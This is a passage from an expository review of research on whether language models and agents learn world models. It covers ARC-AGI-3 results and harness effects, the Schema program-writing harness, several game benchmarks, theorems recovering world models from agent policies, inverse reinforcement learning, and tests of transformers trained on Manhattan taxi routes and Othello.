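To test whether the queries helped only by producing better examples, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same queries and answers as passive examples. It did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself, so part of the benefit came from forming and revising a guess along the way. The passive version also lacked the written analysis that went with the queries, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing a query from the effect of thinking about it.

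The Oracle benchmark used a wider range of puzzles. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* describes its 96 hidden functions, which fall into six types: codes, algorithms, physical motions, electronic circuits, interactive puzzles and the strategy of a game opponent. A model has a fixed number of turns to query each one. Of the 19 models tested, OpenAI's o3 came first on five of the six types. It scored over 70% on most of the easy functions but averaged below 40% on some of the hard tasks. The models were commonly weak at planning and didn't adapt their exploration to what they had just learned.

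### ARC-AGI-3

Much stronger models have appeared since then, and the clearest record of their progress is from a set of games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions and avoid language and outside knowledge. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones in harder puzzles. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions. The foundation published 25 of the 135 games and keeps the rest for its own evaluations and a competition. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

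The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, the level earns (h/a)², up to 1.15. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The extra credit for fast levels can make up for slow levels but not for unfinished ones.

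In a game with six levels, the level weights add up to 21. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth scores 6/21, or about 29%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the agent won 60% of the games.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. The table shows later results on the unpublished games. The standard harness is the common software the foundation uses to compare models.

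| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that the foundation released on 4 December. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

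These results overturn the finding that models can't plan an investigation. They don't show whether newer models have overcome GPT-4o's weakness with passive examples, because an agent in ARC-AGI-3 always chooses its own actions.

### Why the harness matters

A harness is the software around a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness determines which tools the model can use, what information it keeps between requests and how it handles long conversations. The two harnesses in the GPT-6 Astra tests differed in memory. The standard one kept only the notes that the model saved between requests. The other, called a provider adapter, also kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations.

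OpenAI had noticed the importance of memory in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games. *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent actions and some short notes, but not the plans behind those actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first until GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings.

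A player works out a game's rules over hundreds of actions. If a model's reasoning is lost after each action, the model still has a record of the button it pressed but not of what the press was meant to test. Geng and colleagues found a similar effect on a small scale, where GPT-4o learned less from a list of queries and answers than from investigating for itself.

ARC Prize defended its standard harness by saying that leaving out each company's special settings makes comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the higher score is more informative about whether a model can discover a game's rules, because GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both tests. The lower score partly measures how well the model could fit what it had learned into notes.

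### Writing the rules as a program

ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state. Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, makes this explicit by having the language model write its theory of the game as a program. Earlier systems such as WorldCoder also used language models to write programs of this kind, but they typically started with a description of the state and followed a fixed learning procedure. In Schema, the model decides what counts as an object, what to test and when to revise the program. It works in four steps:

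1. The model writes a program that takes the present observation, an action and anything remembered from earlier, and predicts the next observation.
2. The harness replays every recorded action through the program and lists each prediction that differs from what happened. The model revises the program and repeats the replay.
3. The model chooses a target, such as finishing the level or reaching a place where it can test a doubtful rule. A search procedure then looks for a route to the target inside the program, which uses up no actions in the real game.
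4. The harness carries out the route one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it cancels the remaining actions and reports the result to the model.

A mismatch serves the same purpose as a counterexample in L*. The replay in the second step ensures that a repair for the new case doesn't break the explanation of an old one. On one level of a game called LS20, the search in the third step went through 795 different states and found a 15-action route to the goal before the agent made any of those moves.

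Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games. They compared it with coding harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also let a model keep notes and run code.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |

With Schema, Claude Fable 5 finished all 183 levels using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The training data for these models ended before the games came out in March, so the models hadn't already learned the solutions. The scores aren't comparable with those on the unpublished games, which may be harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones with the same harness.

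Zeng and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check on each prediction during play | 52.4% |

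Every removal lowered the score, although with only ten games the order of the four reduced versions may be partly due to chance. The recordings show how each removal lowered the score. In one game, the agent has to join pieces, one of which grows. The version with prose notes kept reconsidering how the pieces connect and needed 1,219 actions to finish a level, while the complete version listed the possible arrangements and needed 279.

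In a game about mirrors, the version without replay changed its program to fix a problem on the third level. The new program got only one of the 16 recorded moves on the first level right, while the old one had got all 16 right. In LS20, the version without checks planned 43 actions, assuming it could use a refuelling station twice. The first action showed this was wrong, because the station disappeared when the player left it. The agent carried out the other 42 actions anyway and ran out of energy.

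A less formal record can also work well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The agent runs on an openly available model with a single graphics processor and no internet connection, and scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard.

### Experiments that cost lives

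DiG-bench, which Ruairidh Battleday and colleagues released in August 2026, puts more weight on choosing good experiments. Zeng and colleagues describe its 70 text games. The screen shows a short string of characters, and each action is a single character. The agent has few lives and a limited number of steps, though many games offer a practice mode. At least one person solved each game on the first attempt. In the creators' tests, the best model, Claude Opus 5, won 71.4% of all games and 40% of those in the two hardest of the seven tiers.

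One puzzle has a hidden rule about strings of the letters a, b, c and d. The agent may test strings freely, but then takes a quiz in which every wrong answer costs a life. GPT-6 Astra, using Schema, made twelve tests on one level:

| Rule in the program | New tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | a: yes | the rule may involve a |
| ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba: no | ba contradicts the rule |
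| starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac: yes | ac contradicts the rule |
| more a's than b's | baa, cad: yes; abba: no | all three fit |

The agent then answered all eight quiz questions correctly. The last three tests were well chosen, because they rearranged the letters of an accepted string, added a second b, and put other letters around an a. But no practice string had more than four letters, so the tests could not rule out a rule that changed at five letters. Only the quiz, with strings of up to six letters, gave evidence against such a rule.

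Over three runs of the 21 public games at medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won an average of 8.7 games with the basic harness and 19.3 with Schema. At maximum effort the averages were 18.0 and 20.3, so the program helped more when the model did less thinking of its own. The hardest tier remained difficult even with Schema. Across all levels of effort, the model won 17 of 27 attempts at that tier with Schema and 5 with the basic harness.

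### Winning without knowing the rules

An agent can win a level without having learned the game's rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives an example. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleports its character. The level was forgiving enough for it to succeed anyway. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Claude Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never finished.

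The scoring limits the reward for such a win. This game has seven levels, so the first carries 1/28 of the weight, and the whole attempt scored about 2%. Finishing every level is a harder test, because a wrong rule has more chances to fail.

The models also failed when they had most of the facts. In a painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six actions that one button rotates a container and another pours paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook LS20, a game about matching a symbol to its target, for the arcade game Breakout. ARC Prize drew these conclusions largely from the models' written reasoning, which can be wrong about how a model reaches its decisions, as Claude's account of its own arithmetic was. The failure on the second level of the clicking game is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

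A program that explains everything so far can still be wrong. On the third level of LS20, Schema had a program that matched all 138 recorded moves. The program predicted that a key would stay orange after the next move, but the key turned blue. It had no rule for the part of the board that changes the key's colour. Replaying the earlier moves could not have revealed this gap, because none of them depended on the missing rule. The short records of the counting game posed the same difficulty, but here the agent can go and look for the missing case.

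An agent trying to win quickly has little reason to explore moves it doesn't need, because under the ARC-AGI-3 scoring every experiment that doesn't help to finish the level lowers the score. L*, by contrast, investigates every move from every state it finds. Claude Opus 4.8 got a perfect score on the mirror game even though its final program still mispredicted one of its 268 recorded moves. A perfect score therefore shows that an agent knew enough to win efficiently, but the agent may never have learned what happens in positions that a good player avoids.

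An agent can also have an accurate model of the rules and still play badly. On the fifth level of LS20, the version of Schema without a search procedure had a program that matched all 252 recorded moves, yet it took 233 actions to finish the level. The complete version took 65.

Correct predictions in a new setting are better evidence that an agent has learned a game's rules than a win is. MazeBench is a world of 256 connected rooms in which players look for 100 gems. In one room, GPT-6 Astra, using Schema, discovered that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Nearly 25,000 actions later, it reached another room with ice. It added the new room's layout to its program, left the movement rules unchanged and planned a 38-action route to the gem. All 38 of its predictions were correct. The agent had learned something about ice in general, but it had not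 mastered the whole world. It collected 33 gems, slightly more than the median of 29 for the fifty best human players, the best of whom collected 80.

Another way to test knowledge of the rules is to ask for all of them. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to build a working copy of a web game that it can only see and operate. There are 25 games at five levels of difficulty. The agent has two hours to click, press keys, restart the game and take screenshots, and it must hand in the copy and a written list of the rules. Language models mark the work against a reference list, checking how closely the copy resembles the original, how many of the rules its code follows, and how many appear in the written list.

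| Model | Appearance | Rules in the code | Rules in the list | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | 67.4% | 54.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 39.4% | 26.6% | 43.0% |
| Grok v4.5 | 45.0% | 22.6% | 16.0% | 27.9% |

The other three models scored between 4.0% and 17.8% overall. All six did best on appearance and worst on the written list. The best copies looked almost exactly like the originals but broke or omitted about a third of the rules. Part of this gap may come from the marking, which gives half marks for a partly correct appearance but none for a partly correct rule in the code. The low list scores also show that an agent's written list can be less complete than the program it has just built.

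More exploration didn't lead to better copies. Claude Opus 4.8 sent an average of 49 requests to each game, including clicks, key presses and screenshots. DeepSeek's model, which scored lowest, sent 288. Qiao and colleagues attribute most of the weaker models' failures to the exploration stage, before the models had started writing their copies.

A language model scores the rules by reading the copy's code, and a second model checks its verdicts. A more direct test would send the same inputs to the copy and the original and compare the results. This would catch a rule that looks correct in the code but fails in play, though only for the inputs tested.

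## What a player's choices reveal about the game

A spectator at a chess tournament never sees a player move a king into check, and almost never sees one give away a queen for nothing. The first move is illegal and the second is only bad, but the spectator can't easily tell which is which from the games alone. This gets harder as the players get better, because strong players avoid more of the moves that the rules allow.

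Suppose a player of the counting game ends every game after exactly nine a's. The rules may allow stopping at any multiple of three, and the player may like to reach nine. Or the rules may allow stopping only at multiples of nine, and the player may want the shortest game that contains an a. Both explanations fit every game this player will ever finish. An observer who can set the player's aim can tell which is right by asking for the shortest game that contains an a. A player who knows the rules will stop at three a's if that is legal and at nine otherwise.

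### Policy, goal and world model

Richens and colleagues draw the player's policy, goal and world model as the corners of a triangle. An observer who knows two of them can try to infer the third.

| What the observer has | What they want | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| world model and goal | policy | which of several equally good moves the player picks |
| world model and policy | goal | almost everything, unless the observer assumes something about how well the player plans |
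| policy for many different goals | world model | an error that shrinks as the player masters longer goals |

Finding the policy is called planning, and finding the goal is called inverse reinforcement learning. Richens and colleagues' theorem is about finding the world model. It requires the player's policy for many goals, because a player with a single goal reveals little about positions that don't serve that goal. The agents that won ARC-AGI-3 games without exploring them are an example.

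### Reading a probability from a choice

The theorem applies to an agent that accepts goals from the observer. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. The agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

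A goal is a series of steps, such as reaching a state or taking an action, and its depth is the number of steps. A goal may also include alternatives, any of which counts as success. The agent must be fairly competent, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of one half must succeed at least 40% of the time.

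Now suppose that a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability p, and that the observer wants to know p. The observer offers the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- press the red button, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most k times
- press the blue button, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than k times

The buttons don't affect the door, and the robot can't push it any better or worse. All it can do is bet on the likelier outcome, and the button it presses reveals its bet. (In the proof, any two of the agent's ordinary actions can serve as the buttons.) The observer repeats the offer with larger and larger values of k and notes where the robot switches from blue to red. If p is 0.3, the interesting offers are these:

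| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best possible agent | Agent with a failure rate of one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.328 | 0.672 | blue | blue |
| 14 | 0.447 | 0.553 | blue | either |
| 15 | 0.569 | 0.431 | red | either |
| 16 | 0.684 | 0.316 | red | red |

The best possible agent switches at 15, so the observer estimates 15/50, or 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of one half may pick the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The agent must still switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the observer's estimate is between 0.28 and 0.32.

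The theorem gives a limit on the error that holds for every environment of this kind. If p̂ is the estimate, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Reaching the door and pushing it is one step and the outcome is another, so 50 pushes take 100 steps. The button adds one more, which gives the goal a depth of 101. For p = 0.3, the limit is √(0.42/100), or about 0.065, with no failures, and √(0.42/50), or about 0.092, at a failure rate of one half. The limit is much higher than the errors in the table because the proof uses an inequality that holds for any distribution. Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n, when δ is small and n is large.

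Deeper goals can make up for an agent's incompetence. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals of depth 1,001 gives the same error limit, 0.065, as a perfect agent at depth 101. The probabilities of rare events are harder to infer. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the error limit at depth 101 would be about 0.0045 even for a perfect agent. That is more than four times the true probability, so an agent can be competent at this depth and still treat the event as impossible.

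When p is 0 or 1, the limit is zero. An agent with any failure rate below 1 can't choose an impossible outcome over a certain one, so in a game without chance the observer learns exactly which moves work. Setting the goal therefore lets the observer tell illegal moves from bad ones. But the goals are defined in terms of the game's states, so the observer must already know them. Feynman's spectators don't know the states and can't set the players' goals.

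### Short-sighted, imperfect and random agents

The recovery depends on goals with several steps. An agent that cares only about the next state needs to know which action is likeliest to produce it, but not how likely that is. If it always opens a door with the left lever, an observer learns that the left lever works at least as well as the right one, but not whether they work 1% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can't use the policy of an agent with only immediate goals to bound any transition probability, even if the agent always chooses the best action.

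A real agent may always fail at some goal, which gives it a failure rate of 1, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. All of them failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well by using a simpler set of either-or questions. With goals of depth 50, the mean error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000.

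Raising the depth to 600 barely reduced the errors, which were still 0.155 and 0.031, probably because the questions recover what the agent believes. A robot that wrongly thinks the door opens half the time will switch buttons at 25, however often the door really opens. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts almost perfectly given its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs instead of the facts. The agents in the experiment did act this way, because each had built an explicit model from its wandering and planned with it. So the experiment shows that questions can recover an agent's model without access to it, but it doesn't test an agent built without one.

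*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some agents can't maintain the required competence as goals get longer. If a deterministic agent is less than optimal and bases each action only on its goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some longer goal at which it does worse. An observer therefore can't get unlimited accuracy from one such agent by giving it longer and longer goals.

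Lu and colleagues' remedy is to certify one transition at a time, using only goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions in a 625-cell maze, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops. But certification requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so it helps an auditor who knows the game more than an observer who is trying to discover it. They also show that, for goals the agent handles badly, an observer can construct a wrong model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent.

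An agent might also try to avoid learning the probabilities by choosing at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the buttons by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. For 50 pushes of the door and no failures, the error is at most about 0.106 instead of 0.065.

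Cifuentes also found much simpler questions for deterministic agents. The offer of "at most k or more than k", written out in full, lists every possible sequence of 50 outcomes, about 10¹⁵ of them. In the simpler questions, the agent only has to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures to open. If p = 0.3, a perfect agent would rather bet on three failures in a row (probability 0.7³ = 0.343) than on one opening, but would rather bet on one opening than on four failures in a row (0.7⁴ = 0.240). These two choices alone show that p is between 0.275 and 0.318.

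The same paper extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only partly. Even if every state looks identical to the agent, its policy still reveals the transition probabilities, because the observer states the goals in terms of the hidden states. After pressing a button, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it often enough, without ever knowing where it is. Its only real decision is which button to press, and for that it needs to know p. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can see, and that it might also fail if the agent had to hurry. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead assume that the observer can restart the environment, and they recover a model that predicts the agent's observations.

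### Does the agent contain the model?

Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents contain world models. They argue that one procedure can recover a world model from the policy alone, for every agent and environment that meet their conditions. The policy therefore carries enough information to simulate the environment, whatever the agent is made of. If the agent is a neural network, its activations determine its policy, so they must carry that information too. They add that a probe trained to find the state in a network's activations may itself supply part of the world model, whereas their procedure involves no training.

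They also distinguish their theorem from the 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite as proof that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it. They say the older theorem shows only that the controller's action is a fixed function of the state. A controller that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition.

The objection is that an agent can carry information without storing or using it as a model. Suppose the robot has a list with blue as the button to press for every k up to 14 and red from 15 onwards. The number 0.3 isn't in the list. The observer calculates it by dividing 15 by 50, using the mathematics of repeated trials. The robot doesn't need a model for the rest of the task either, since Cifuentes's proof shows that it can follow the list and then move at random. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so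 an agent with a list of about 100,000 entries would achieve the best possible score on all the goals in the proof. Its list resembles the table of tic-tac-toe positions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg declined to call a model.

The proof can't exclude such a list, because it doesn't use the agent's competence at every goal. Richens and colleagues say that it needs only a small set of goals, and they present this as a strength because it makes the theorem apply to more agents. A list would still be a poor explanation of a truly general agent, because it would be useless for goals it didn't cover. The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, and Cifuentes calculates that the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with n, so no list could cover them all.

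Another reply is that something must have learned the probabilities in order to write the list. In the conference version of *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) claim that a sufficiently general agent "must have learned" a predictive model. This is easier to defend than saying the agent "contains" one, as long as the learning includes whatever process produced the policy.

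Richens and colleagues concede much of the objection. They say the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The model also doesn't have to be a separate part of the agent. Zhu describes systems in which a single network predicts both what will happen and what to do. The theorem therefore establishes a world model in the broad sense of a version of the rules in any form. Whether that is enough for a representation is a further question.

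### When the goal is unknown

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked what an observer who knows the rules can infer about a player's goal from the player's behaviour. They described the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. Assuming that the player behaves optimally, they worked out which reward functions would make the observed policy optimal. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition that, in every state, the player's action must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any other action.

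The condition is a set of inequalities, so many rewards satisfy it. Suppose a walker can visit either a shop worth x or a library worth y, and each reward loses 10% of its value per minute of delay. The walker passes the shop and visits a library one minute further on, so 0.9y is at least x. In another town, the library is three minutes beyond the shop and the walker stops at the shop, so x is at least 0.729y. The shop is therefore worth between 0.729 and 0.9 times as much as the library. More towns would narrow the range, but none would rule out multiplying both values by ten, or setting both to zero, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

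Multiplying every reward by ten is harmless because it doesn't change what the player prefers. Ng and Russell excluded a reward of zero everywhere by looking for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir instead calculated a probability for each possible reward function, which shows the observer how much remains uncertain.

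Players also make mistakes. One family of inverse reinforcement learning methods treats them as noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, but not always. This family includes the form that *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls the most popular. In the simplest version, the probability of each option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so a player who picks one of two options 73% of the time values it one unit more than the other. Under this assumption, the frequency of mistakes shows how strongly the player prefers one option.

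The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If a chess player regularly overlooks attacks by knights, the method leads us to conclude that the player doesn't much mind losing the attacked pieces. Inferring the player's goal and weaknesses together would be better, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate them.

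They split a player into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all the player's skill, biases and blunders. Any reward function fits any policy if the planner is strange enough. For a chess player, these combinations all produce exactly the same moves:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|
| to win | plans ahead, with typical human mistakes |
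| to lose | plans ahead for the opposite of what they want, with the same mistakes |
| to make exactly the moves they make | takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| to avoid exactly the moves they make | takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| nothing | follows a fixed list of moves, whatever the reward |

Watching more games doesn't show which combination of a goal and a way of choosing moves produced a player's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the player would do in every situation, and different combinations still fit equally well.

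Choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it, may not reveal what the player wants. A program that contains any planner and reward that fit the player's moves can calculate those moves. With a few more instructions, it can produce the planner and reward for a player who wants exactly those moves, or for one who wants nothing. These odd combinations are therefore never much more complex than the simplest one that fits. The sensible combination is probably more complex than that, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this last step, citing people's disagreement about which choices are rational.

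The player who wants to lose is a more serious problem because that case doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra instructions and leaves the moves unchanged, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. A contrived programming language could still favour the sensible combination by making the double reversal take many more instructions, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language does this.

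The combinations agree about every move, so an observer who only wants to predict the player can ignore the difference. The difference matters to someone who wants to help, since advice on winning would be wrong for a player who wants to lose. People often agree about each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, such as that somebody who enters a tournament probably wants to win. They call these normative assumptions, and think a few might be enough to infer the rest from data.

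### Rebuilding a strategy from play

An observer can try to predict a player by reconstructing its policy directly, without inferring its goal. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this. It used 75 hidden programs, 15 for each of five games, including poker and a game in which snakes compete for food. Language models had written the programs for earlier competitions, and the longest had about 440 lines.

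The learner knows the game but never sees the hidden program's code. In each of five rounds, it studies 20 new matches between the hidden program and various opponents, then revises its own version of the program. It may also write up to five opponents per round to draw out informative behaviour. Writing opponents is less powerful than making queries in L*, because the learner can't put the hidden program in a chosen position and has to steer the game there through play.

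The score compares the learner's program with the hidden one in positions from matches the learner hasn't seen. The size of each error counts, so in poker, betting 90 chips when the hidden program bets 100 is a much smaller error than folding. Each learner starts with a simple program, and its score is the percentage by which it reduces that program's distance from the hidden one in its best round. The twelve models tested scored between 34% and 72%, and GPT-5 scored highest.

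Rahmani and colleagues also ran four of the models without letting them write opponents. Writing opponents improved the result in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the stronger models benefited most. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average distance fell by 0.052 for DeepSeek v4 Pro and 0.013 for GPT-5, and hardly changed for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that would survive long enough to expose the hidden program to more situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often wrote opponents that did nothing. The smaller differences may be partly noise, since most models had only one attempt at each program, and repeated runs of one model varied widely in three of the five games.

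Language models can do better than these scores. GPT-5.5's average distance fell from 0.15 to 0.08 with a more capable harness and more reasoning, and the test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. But even a perfect score would show only that the two programs agree in the positions tested.

An imperfect reconstruction can still be useful. Rahmani and colleagues asked five models to write programs that would beat a hidden one. Every model won more often with the opponent's reconstructed code than with no information about the opponent, and most often with the true code. The models that did worst without information gained the most.

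## Testing a model's outputs for a coherent world

Someone who knows the rules of a domain can use them to check what a trained model has learned. The simplest check is to count how often the model's next move is legal. A high score is weak evidence, because in many games almost any move is legal. In the counting game, a and b are legal after every history, so a network that always plays b never breaks a rule, even though it doesn't count anything.

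Vafa, Chen and colleagues give a larger example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). In their version of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. A model that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions.

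Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if it permits exactly the legal moves after every legal history. But a model can be right about the next move almost every time and still be far from meeting this condition. Two boards can allow the same moves for many turns and differ only in how soon a column fills up. For one such pair, distinguishing the boards takes at least four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. A model that confuses these boards may play legally for a long time.

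### Testing whole continuations

By the Myhill–Nerode argument, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they have the same legal continuations. Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests. A network gives nearly every sequence some probability, so they count a continuation as permitted only if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

The compression test uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The tester samples 30 continuations that the model permits after one history and checks whether the model also permits them after the other. If the model rejects any of them, the pair fails. The score is the share of pairs that pass. In the counting game, the empty history and aaa lead to the same state. Suppose a network has learned the false rule that the player may stop only after zero or three a's. It permits the same next moves after both histories,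 so checking only the next move would not reveal the error. But it permits "a, a, a, stop" after the empty history and not after aaa, so it fails the test.

The distinction test uses pairs of histories that lead to different states. For each pair, the tester lists continuations that are legal after the first history but become illegal after the second at their last move. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also permits after the first history and forbids after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are correct under the rules. For example, "a, stop" is legal after aa but not after a. A model with the false rule "stop only after no a's" forbids it after both, so it misses this difference.

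The compression test is hard to pass. If each move had one chance in a thousand of causing a disagreement, independently of the others, 30 continuations of 50 moves each would all pass only 22% of the time. A low score may therefore mean that the model treats the two histories as different states, or that it makes occasional errors in long continuations.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. They represented the borough as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions such as N or SW, and an end marker. The model never receives a map, so it has to use the sequences to learn where each turn leads. A state here is the current intersection and the destination.

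They trained separate models on three kinds of route: shortest routes, routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| shortest with traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

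All three models produced valid routes between new pairs of places 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97% of the time but passed the compression test for only a tenth of states. The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time. When the researchers looked only one move ahead, this model scored 100%.

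The same contrast appeared in Othello, a board game where players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's discs. A model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Vafa explains in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that random players would show "even the bad moves championship players wouldn't make".

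To show the failures, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's rides between 6,400 random pairs of places. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and added real streets wherever a ride was legal. When a ride took an impossible turn, the algorithm added whichever false street let the ride continue longest. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

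For comparison, they randomly changed directions in correct rides, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from these rides was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random slips in writing out directions. But the model could still have the right map and sometimes lose track of its position.

The detour test shows why the failures matter in practice. With a set probability at each step, the tester replaces the model's turn with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. With detours at 10% of steps, the shortest-route model completed only 6% of its rides validly, while the random-walk model completed all of them. With detours at 75% of steps, the random-walk model's rate fell to 51%.

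### A faithful map that the model sometimes misreads

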